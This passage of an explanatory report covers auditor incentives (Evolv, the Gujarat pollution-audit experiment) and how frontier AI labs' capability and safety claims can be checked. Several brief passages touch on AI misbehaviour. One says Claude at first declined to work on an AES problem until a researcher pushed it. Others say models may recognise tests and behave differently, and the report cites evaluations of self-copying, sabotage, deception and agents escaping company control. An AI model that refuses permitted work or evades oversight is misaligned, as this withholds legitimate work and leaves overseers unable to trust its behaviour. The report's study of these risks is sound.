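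No court ruled on the allegations. Evolv neither admitted nor denied them in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The settlement imposed no fine, but it let certain schools cancel their contracts and barred Evolv from misrepresenting its products' performance, including the results of any testing.

Evolv replied that it disagreed with the allegations and was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology" (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, 2024). That statement is hard to reconcile with the first count, which alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings. Still, the FTC did not say the scanner was useless, and a school worried mainly about guns might reasonably have bought one after reading all 52 pages.

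Evolv may also have had a reason to keep some results private, since a list of weapons that get past a scanner would help an attacker. IPVM reported that Evolv demanded non-disclosure agreements from people who wanted to see the full report, so some customers may have read it. But the public version could have included the finding that the scanner did much worse on large knives than on guns, without naming any model or setting. The testers said that Evolv should inform potential clients.

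A contract signed before the test could have prevented most of this by setting the criteria, letting Evolv correct factual errors and giving NCS4 the final decision on what to publish. Evolv could still have paid for the work, as long as the report disclosed the payment.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

None of these cases can show how much it matters who pays the auditor, because nobody knows what an auditor paid by someone else would have reported. The best evidence comes from audits of industrial pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

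From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the regulator. Plants in the experiment's comparison group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The system had safeguards on paper, including a three-year limit on auditing the same plant and loss of certification for false reports.

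The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
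- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare reports with independent readings in both groups.

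| Result near the end of the experiment | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that backchecks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings of all pollutants that audits wrongly put within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Auditors under the old system put nearly three-quarters of their dust readings in this range, where a plant appears to comply without looking suspiciously clean. In the last row, 56 percent of backcheck readings under the old system were within the limit, while auditors reported a share about 29 percentage points higher. The reform removed roughly four-fifths of that excess.

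Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system. Better auditors joining the reformed system therefore cannot explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

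The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made the reductions and mostly remained above it. Accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time when readings were more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10 percent when they were up to one and a half times the limit.

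Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, so they introduced random assignment, central payment at a higher fee and backchecks together. Their separate effects therefore can't be determined from the experiment. There is some separate evidence for paying auditors for accuracy, because the pollution they reported under the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when this pay began. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed that season.

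The parts of the reform probably also depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. With backchecks alone, plants could still look for a lenient auditor, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements. The result therefore only weakly supports a reform that adopts just the cheapest part.

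The experiment had other limits. It lasted two years, and the researchers acknowledged that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. Plants under both systems knew the audit dates in advance and could run cleaner on those days. The method also required measuring the same pollutant again in the same place. A second auditor could re-score HireVue's recorded interviews if the company kept the old software version, but could not listen again for a shot fired in Chicago in 2020.

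### Who should pay the auditor

In every market for third-party audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. There are good reasons for this arrangement. The company holds the records and can grant access quickly, and the public does not have to pay for checking a private product. Learning a complicated client's business is expensive, so assigning a new auditor every year would waste much of that work. Many voluntary audits would not happen unless the company arranged them. ORCAA credited HireVue for arranging its audit, remarking that most companies never undertake an independent audit of their algorithms.

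Defenders of the arrangement also argue that reputation should keep auditors honest, because an auditor with many clients could lose them all if one false report came to light. Reputation had not stopped widespread false reporting in Gujarat, though a related paper by the same team found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more there. Duflo and colleagues also cite research that compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

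| Who hires and pays the auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Quick access to records and staff | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| The buyer | Can test the product where it will be used | May want to defend a purchase; each buyer repeats the expense |
| Investors or insurers | Lose money if the report is wrong | May keep the results to themselves |
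| A regulator or central pool | The company cannot choose or dismiss the auditor | Needs legal powers; the public body may have its own stake |

The dispute over the US aviation regulator's tests of the neutron-based bomb detector showed that a public payer may not be neutral. Who supplies the money probably matters less than who can choose the auditor, set the fee and end the contract. A regulator could charge every company in an industry a levy and use it to pay auditors it assigns at random. The companies would still bear the cost, but no auditor could win more work by pleasing them. A smaller step would be to make the company pay the full fee in advance, as New York's attorney general arranged with the credit-rating agencies in 2008. The agency then keeps its fee even if the rating is unfavourable, though it may still worry about losing the next contract.

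*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of frontier labs disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry. It recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and says that alternative payment models should be "urgently explored". It also recommends a non-profit body to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. That body could serve the same purpose as the backchecks in Gujarat, but only if it repeated some of the auditors' tests rather than just reviewing their paperwork.

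Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for these labs than for textile plants, because there are only a few labs and few auditors have the expertise to examine their models. An auditor with so few possible clients also has more to lose from offending one of them.

Brundage and colleagues would let companies and auditors publish a redacted summary and give the full report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators. Labs should keep some details secret, but Evolv's customers also had a favourable summary of a longer document. To prevent a repeat, the proposal would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the summary if the auditor wrote it and a regulator always received the full report, because the regulator could compare the two.

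## Checking frontier labs' capability claims

Frontier labs sometimes publish a proof or a working attack with a claim, so anyone with the right skills can check it without an auditor. Other claims are harder to check. A benchmark score depends on how the lab ran the test, and only people who have seen a secret discovery can confirm it. Claims that AI speeds up work are the hardest, because the checker has to find out how long the work would have taken without AI.

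### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a formally written proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. It works the same way whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof, so the author's reputation and motives don't matter.

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The conjecture concerns how many edges separate two corners of a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape that can have any number of dimensions. Hirsch originally asked whether the number of sides minus the number of dimensions is always enough. It is for a cube, which has six sides, three dimensions, and opposite corners three edges apart. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5 percent more, so mathematicians asked instead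 whether some polynomial formula in the two numbers would always be enough. OpenAI's model proved that no such formula exists.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts wrote that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. That is reasonable here, though it would be careless with an ordinary manuscript. Kalai, who led an online collaboration that tried to settle the conjecture in 2010, also accepted the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). Specialists knew the conjecture was false before most of them had learned why, and Kalai's colleague Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new results.

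As with the VIPER chip's specification, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim. OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is an example. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4, or 2.25.

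*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof came in two parts. On 2 October OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is achievable. Mathematicians checked this part in the traditional way, by proving it again. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and three other researchers extended the result to every field (any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also appeared by the end of October. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean.

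Maier read the short formal statement. It describes programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and states that the best exponent is 9/4. The paper's own theorem also allows division, but this makes little difference, since Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields a program can avoid division without raising the exponent. The paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each matrix size. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, for example, takes at least 500 million, compared with a trillion by the textbook method. The Lean proof covers the exponent but not that minimum.

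Many of OpenAI's other results have no formal proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of nearly 190 of the papers, marks which families of results have one and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the rest "could have issues". In October the company withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry after somebody found a sign error. None of the three had been checked in Lean. A reader with little time should therefore look first for the catalogue's mark showing a Lean proof.

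A valid proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show how many other problems the model tried, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. A vendor's demonstration can leave out the same information. Because these problems were open, though, nobody could have rehearsed the proofs, and the solutions couldn't have been in the model's training data. A proof also doesn't have to be useful to a customer. Huiberts noted that the smallest counterexample OpenAI's method builds to the Hirsch conjecture has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and that practical software for such problems doesn't work the way the conjecture assumes.

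### Results that outsiders can rerun

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found where the seeds of some widely used cryptographic standards came from. The standards use mathematical objects called elliptic curves to sign and protect data. Each published curve comes from a seed, a string of 160 bits that a program scrambles into one of the curve's parameters. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried seed after seed until it found a curve it could break. The best account was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

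Claude found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock. Anyone can test this by starting the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and taking 20 bytes at a time. The 1,842nd string is the published seed of P-256, one of those curves. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer, verified the claim with his own version of the program and then paid the bounty. He described the check in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

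The match could hardly be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and trying 8,000 strings for each second gives roughly 2^39 candidates. If the real seed had come from somewhere else, the chance of any candidate matching it would be about 1 in 2^121. Several other curves also match.

Valsorda separated this from the question of a backdoor. About half of the seeds that the procedure accepts never appeared in the standard, and nobody has explained why. The NSA might therefore have had some choice. He assumed it could have chosen any second in two years (26 bits of freedom) and any of the first 16 candidates (4 more bits), for a total of 30 bits. The only published idea for exploiting such a choice needed 70 bits, so he concluded that the discovery rules it out.

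Anthropic's attack on HAWK was also easy to verify. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours of work, for about $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still too strong to break in practice, so the claim about them rests on mathematics alone.

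HAWK's designers accepted the attack and withdrew their scheme. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a neutral expert's would be, because they had good reason to look for a mistake. But they questioned how much credit the model deserved. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), one of the designers, Leo Ducas, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of those attempts, thought only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week.

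These remarks affect the comparison with people, not the claim that the attack works. That comparison is much harder to settle. The experts had supplied most of the ideas, but they hadn't taken the last step in two years, and a model took it in less than a week.

Anthropic's other main result that month was harder to check, even though Claude found both in about the same time. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers study weaker versions with fewer rounds, and Claude sped up the best attack of its type on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack would still require about 2^105 encrypted messages, so nobody can test it by running it. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the method was right. Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck in cryptography research.

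In the AES work, Claude was at first too pessimistic about what AI could do. It would not work on the problem and wrote that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher told it several times to look for something hard instead. Anthropic published these prompts and Claude's reasoning, so readers can judge how much the researcher contributed.

### FrontierMath and the conditions behind a score

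Unlike a single proof, a benchmark has a fixed set of problems, so failures count as well as successes. An outsider can check the score by running the same model on the same problems, but only if the lab has released the model and the benchmark's owner allows it. The dispute over FrontierMath shows how much can differ between two runs.

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original, difficult math problems with answers that a program can check. The leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest problems, expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least". On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored about 25 percent. The released o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025.

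TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025) set out the likely reasons for the lower score, drawing on Epoch, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested both versions of o3 on its own benchmark.

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | About 25% | About 10% |
| Model | Unreleased version of o3 | Released version, tuned for use in products |
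| Computing power per problem | "Aggressive" settings | Less, as far as outsiders could tell |
| Problem set | Probably an early set of 180 | Later set of 290 |

Chance can't account for the gap, because the margin of error was about six percentage points for the first score and under four for the second. The change of problems can't account for all of it either, at least if the later set included the earlier one. A model that solved 45 of the first 180 problems and failed every new one would still score 45/290, or 15.5 percent. The model or the computing power must have made a difference. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing power. OpenAI had not invented its higher score, but it had used a system that customers could not buy.

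People had another reason to be suspicious, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and Epoch did not disclose this until the day of the o3 announcement. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was preparing. OpenAI had promised orally not to train on the material. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch's leaders admitted that they should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

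OpenAI's funding doesn't show that it cheated, and a benchmark this expensive might not have existed without that money. The best safeguard was the set of 50 held-out problems. If a model had learned the solutions to the other problems, it would do conspicuously better on them than on the held-out set.

The doubts about o3's score were reasonable, but language models were soon able to do this kind of mathematics. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder level called Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of it, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved. Less than two years after Tao's forecast, Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

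### Choosing which score to publish

A lab can also improve its score without changing its model, by testing many versions and publishing only the best. Researchers complained that labs did this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A model's rating goes up when it wins, as in chess.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick model had a rating of 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard, enough for second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta disclosed that this version was experimental, but many readers missed the disclosure. The version that people could download later ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its own leaderboard rules.

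Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A few large companies could do this and withdraw the scores they didn't like. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the votes, which could help them train models to please the voters.

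Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions of a model and chooses the one with the best score. If chance moves each rating by about 10 points in either direction, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. A model rated 20 points above another wins only about 53 percent of their contests, but that lead can be worth several places near the top of the ranking. If the company then releases that version and new visitors vote on it, its rating will drift back down. Any lasting advantage comes from real differences between the versions, such as a chattier style.

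LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its policy on private testing had been public for more than a year. It argued that companies that submit fewer models are not treated unfairly, because any company is free to submit more. This is a fair answer to the charge of favouritism, though small laboratories can hardly afford to build 27 versions. But it doesn't help readers judge how good the published model is. For that, the leaderboard would have to show how many versions the company had tried, or discard the votes from the private tests and start again after release.

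Contamination also distorts scores, because models learn from enormous collections of text that may include the questions and answers of well-known tests. If a fifth of a test's questions have leaked, and a model gets all of those right but only half of the others, it will score 60 percent instead of 50.

The best way to detect contamination is to write new questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned more than a thousand new arithmetic problems that matched a popular test in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that could more readily reproduce the old questions tended to drop further. Contamination had inflated several weaker models' scores, but it did not explain the performance of the most capable models, whose scores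 hardly dropped.

### A discovery with its methods withheld

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. In the statement (Anthropic, 2026), they withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. Publication would help attackers before the owners of vulnerable systems had time to switch.

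Outsiders can't rerun an attack on an unnamed algorithm, so they have to rely on someone who has seen the evidence. AI companies went to the US government first, and on 2 December the NSA warned that they had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptographic systems in current use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

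This is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, because the British agency has the expertise to judge them and sells no AI models. But it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so the two governments' statements are not fully independent. An outsider also can't tell from the word "valid" whether British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves.

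Later actions also support the claim. The NSA urged a faster move to the new standards, even though such a move is expensive and disruptive. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They would have little reason to do this for publicity.

The intermediaries have confirmed only part of what a reader might want to know. The public has no figures for how much easier the attacks become, how long the models worked or how much researchers helped them. Such details made the HAWK claim informative as a claim about AI.

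In some cases a company can prove that an attack works without revealing how. An outsider makes a new key and hands over only the public half, and the company returns a forged signature. This would convince any expert, but it would reveal which algorithm the attack breaks, and it is impossible if the attack is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to finish. The company can also publish a digital fingerprint of its secret report. When it releases the report, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that the company had the result by the date it published the fingerprint, but not that the result is correct.

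### Whether AI makes people faster

Companies often claim that AI makes their staff more productive. As with the savings Digital reported from XCON, someone has to guess how the work would have gone without the system. The usual evidence is that staff say they work faster.

The research organisation METR tested this with a randomised experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large public software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, typically taking about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The tasks done without AI served as the comparison, replacing the guess.

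The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. They took 19 percent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), yet afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The finding that they misjudged their speed has held up better than the finding that AI slowed them down. If experienced people can misjudge their own speed by that much, employee surveys are poor evidence of productivity.

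The slowdown applied to programmers who knew their projects extremely well and used early-2025 AI tools. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing it, but people who thought AI was overrated often did. The result soon went out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Programmers from the original group now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals included zero.

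METR thought that these figures probably understated the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI halved the time for half of a programmer's tasks and did nothing for the rest, the true saving would be 25 percent, assuming all the tasks took equally long without AI. But a programmer who held back every task that AI sped up would show no saving. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and did other things while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

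Like Sviokla at Baroid, METR was running out of people who still worked without the tool being studied. Such people become harder to find as a tool becomes more useful. METR said it would redesign the study.

Even a reliable figure for how much AI speeds up single tasks would not show how much it speeds up a whole organisation. Suppose writing code takes up 30 percent of a research team's time, and AI makes it ten times faster. The team's work then takes 73 percent as long as before, so the team is only 1.37 times as fast overall. Most of its time still goes on other work, such as deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish.

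In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A company that sells AI has little to gain from playing down how much AI helps it, although it might want to reassure regulators.

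In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His account and the October report could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Progress may get harder every year, in which case the rate would have fallen without AI's help instead of holding steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about newer models than the report covered.

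To find out how much AI speeds up its work, a lab would have to know how fast it would have moved without AI, and its capability index can't show that. It could randomly choose which of its smaller projects may use the newest model and compare how long they take. But a lab in a close race would give up speed on half of those projects, and its researchers might object to working without the model, as programmers in METR's study objected to working without AI.

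## Checking frontier labs' safety claims

One working attack on HAWK was enough to show that Claude could find such attacks, but no number of refusals can show that a model will never help someone build a weapon. A safety claim has to hold for every use of a model, including uses nobody has thought of, so a clean test makes the claim more likely but a single failure can refute it. The lab may also change the model or its safeguards a week after the test. Much of the evidence is confidential, so outsiders need the lab's permission to see it.

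### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 independent requests for dangerous chemistry and gets no harmful answers. If the model's true rate of harmful answers were 1 percent, the chance of seeing none would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9 percent

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the tester can therefore rule out only rates above about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of clean trials, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If people sent the model a million such requests daily, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 harmful answers a day. At the same rate, an attacker who made 69 independent attempts would have an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

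The limit applies only to the kind of request in the test. Three hundred blunt questions in English reveal little about how a model responds to a user who splits the task into harmless-looking parts or writes in another language. If the 300 requests are rewordings of a few questions, they count as far fewer than 300 independent trials. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 2 percent. Models can sometimes recognise a test, so a clean result may show only how they behave when they recognise one, as emissions tests did with Volkswagen's cars.

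Labs often avoid part of this problem by arguing that a model is too weak to cause the harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how labs' policies set thresholds for capabilities such as helping with biological weapons or automating AI research. The labs promise stronger security and safeguards when a model approaches a threshold. A model that plainly lacks one of these capabilities is safe in that respect, whatever anyone asks it. But a poor test result can also mean that the tester prompted the model badly, and the argument no longer works once models do well on the tests.

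The lab then has to argue that a capable model won't cause harm, or that something will stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It breaks the argument into eight claims, including that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and that the company's monitoring and other defences would probably prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

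Dividing the argument into steps lets a critic challenge a single step, but the steps may share a weakness. Three defences that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail in one case in a thousand if they were independent, but in one case in ten if the same blind spot caused every failure.

### Who tests the models, and on what terms

Several organisations test frontier models before release. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists what some of these organisations examined.

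| Tester | What it examined |
|---|---|
| METR, a non-profit | Automating AI research, copying itself without permission, sabotage |
| Apollo Research | Covert and deceptive actions |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | The same capabilities, and attempts to break through safeguards |

The terms that the institute recorded allowed evaluators to publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. The company wrote its own summary of the evaluators' main findings.

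Britain's AI Security Institute has been building its team since November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls the team one of the largest of its kind in the world. Governments can bring weapons knowledge that private testers lack, but like private testers, they depend on the labs for most other evidence.

METR (2026) gave an unusually full account of the terms on which it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It had access to the model and its visible reasoning for ten business days, which left time for only a few tests of its own, including one of open-ended research followed by a written report. Its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's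 own document about the model.

In an assessment like this, METR can spot a weak argument or an implausible score, but it can't confirm that the scores are right, since it did not rerun most of the 212 benchmarks. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though labs have given it access and free use of their models. Labs therefore can't use a fee to pressure METR, but a lab it displeases could still end its access.

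Testing one model before release also misses what happens inside the company, where staff may use stronger models for months. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that examined this internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might start operating outside the companies' control. Except where the report noted otherwise, METR did not omit anything important to its conclusions because a company asked it to.

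### A survey of sixteen employees

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. A model that could do AI research unaided might advance AI faster than people could make it safe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's own tests could no longer establish this because the model had reached the top of most of them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

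METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined an employee survey whose key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have picked the same answer as one who put it at 0.1 percent. METR objected that such coarse answers could not support a claim of very low risk, and recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent.

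Five of the 16 employees did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had changed their minds on reflection. But METR learned through correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people thought the chance was below 50 percent and one had not said.

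The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic went back only to the employees whose answers implied more risk. Anyone who had picked "unlikely" by mistake had no chance to correct it. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced people. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

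METR treated the sample size as a minor problem. Even if the 16 employees had been a random sample and had all agreed from the start, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could have disagreed, by the same reasoning as for the 300 clean trials. METR also doubted that employees could judge such questions well, because it had found in its own experiment that programmers misjudged how much AI affected their speed.

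Its most important criticism, which would have applied even to a perfect survey, was that ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger. Anthropic had asked whether AI could replace a researcher completely, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

METR found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish" that the risk was very low, but agreed that it probably was. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any credible report, after people had used Opus 4.6 for months, of it automating a risky field of research. This absence is stronger evidence than it would usually be for a rare event, because many people had a reason to try to automate their research and would probably have talked about it if they had succeeded.

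The review took two months. METR received Anthropic's additional material on 6 March, sent the two final versions of its review on 27 April, and published them on 8 May (METR, 2026). In one version METR assessed the report as it stood, and in the other it allowed for corrections that Anthropic was expected to make, including one to the miscounted answer. Neither version covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

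Because the arrangement was a pilot, Anthropic could redact or even veto the review, but it did neither. An unused veto still matters, because readers of other reviews can't tell whether an unfavourable one was suppressed. Anthropic reduced that problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing had appeared.

### Better access and missing evidence

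Three METR staff, working on similar terms, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

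On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), there were six evaluators, and Anthropic could not veto their findings.

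Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and it heavily redacted the first major result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions existed and list important evidence it could not discuss.

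The wider access also led METR to a less reassuring conclusion than in May. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

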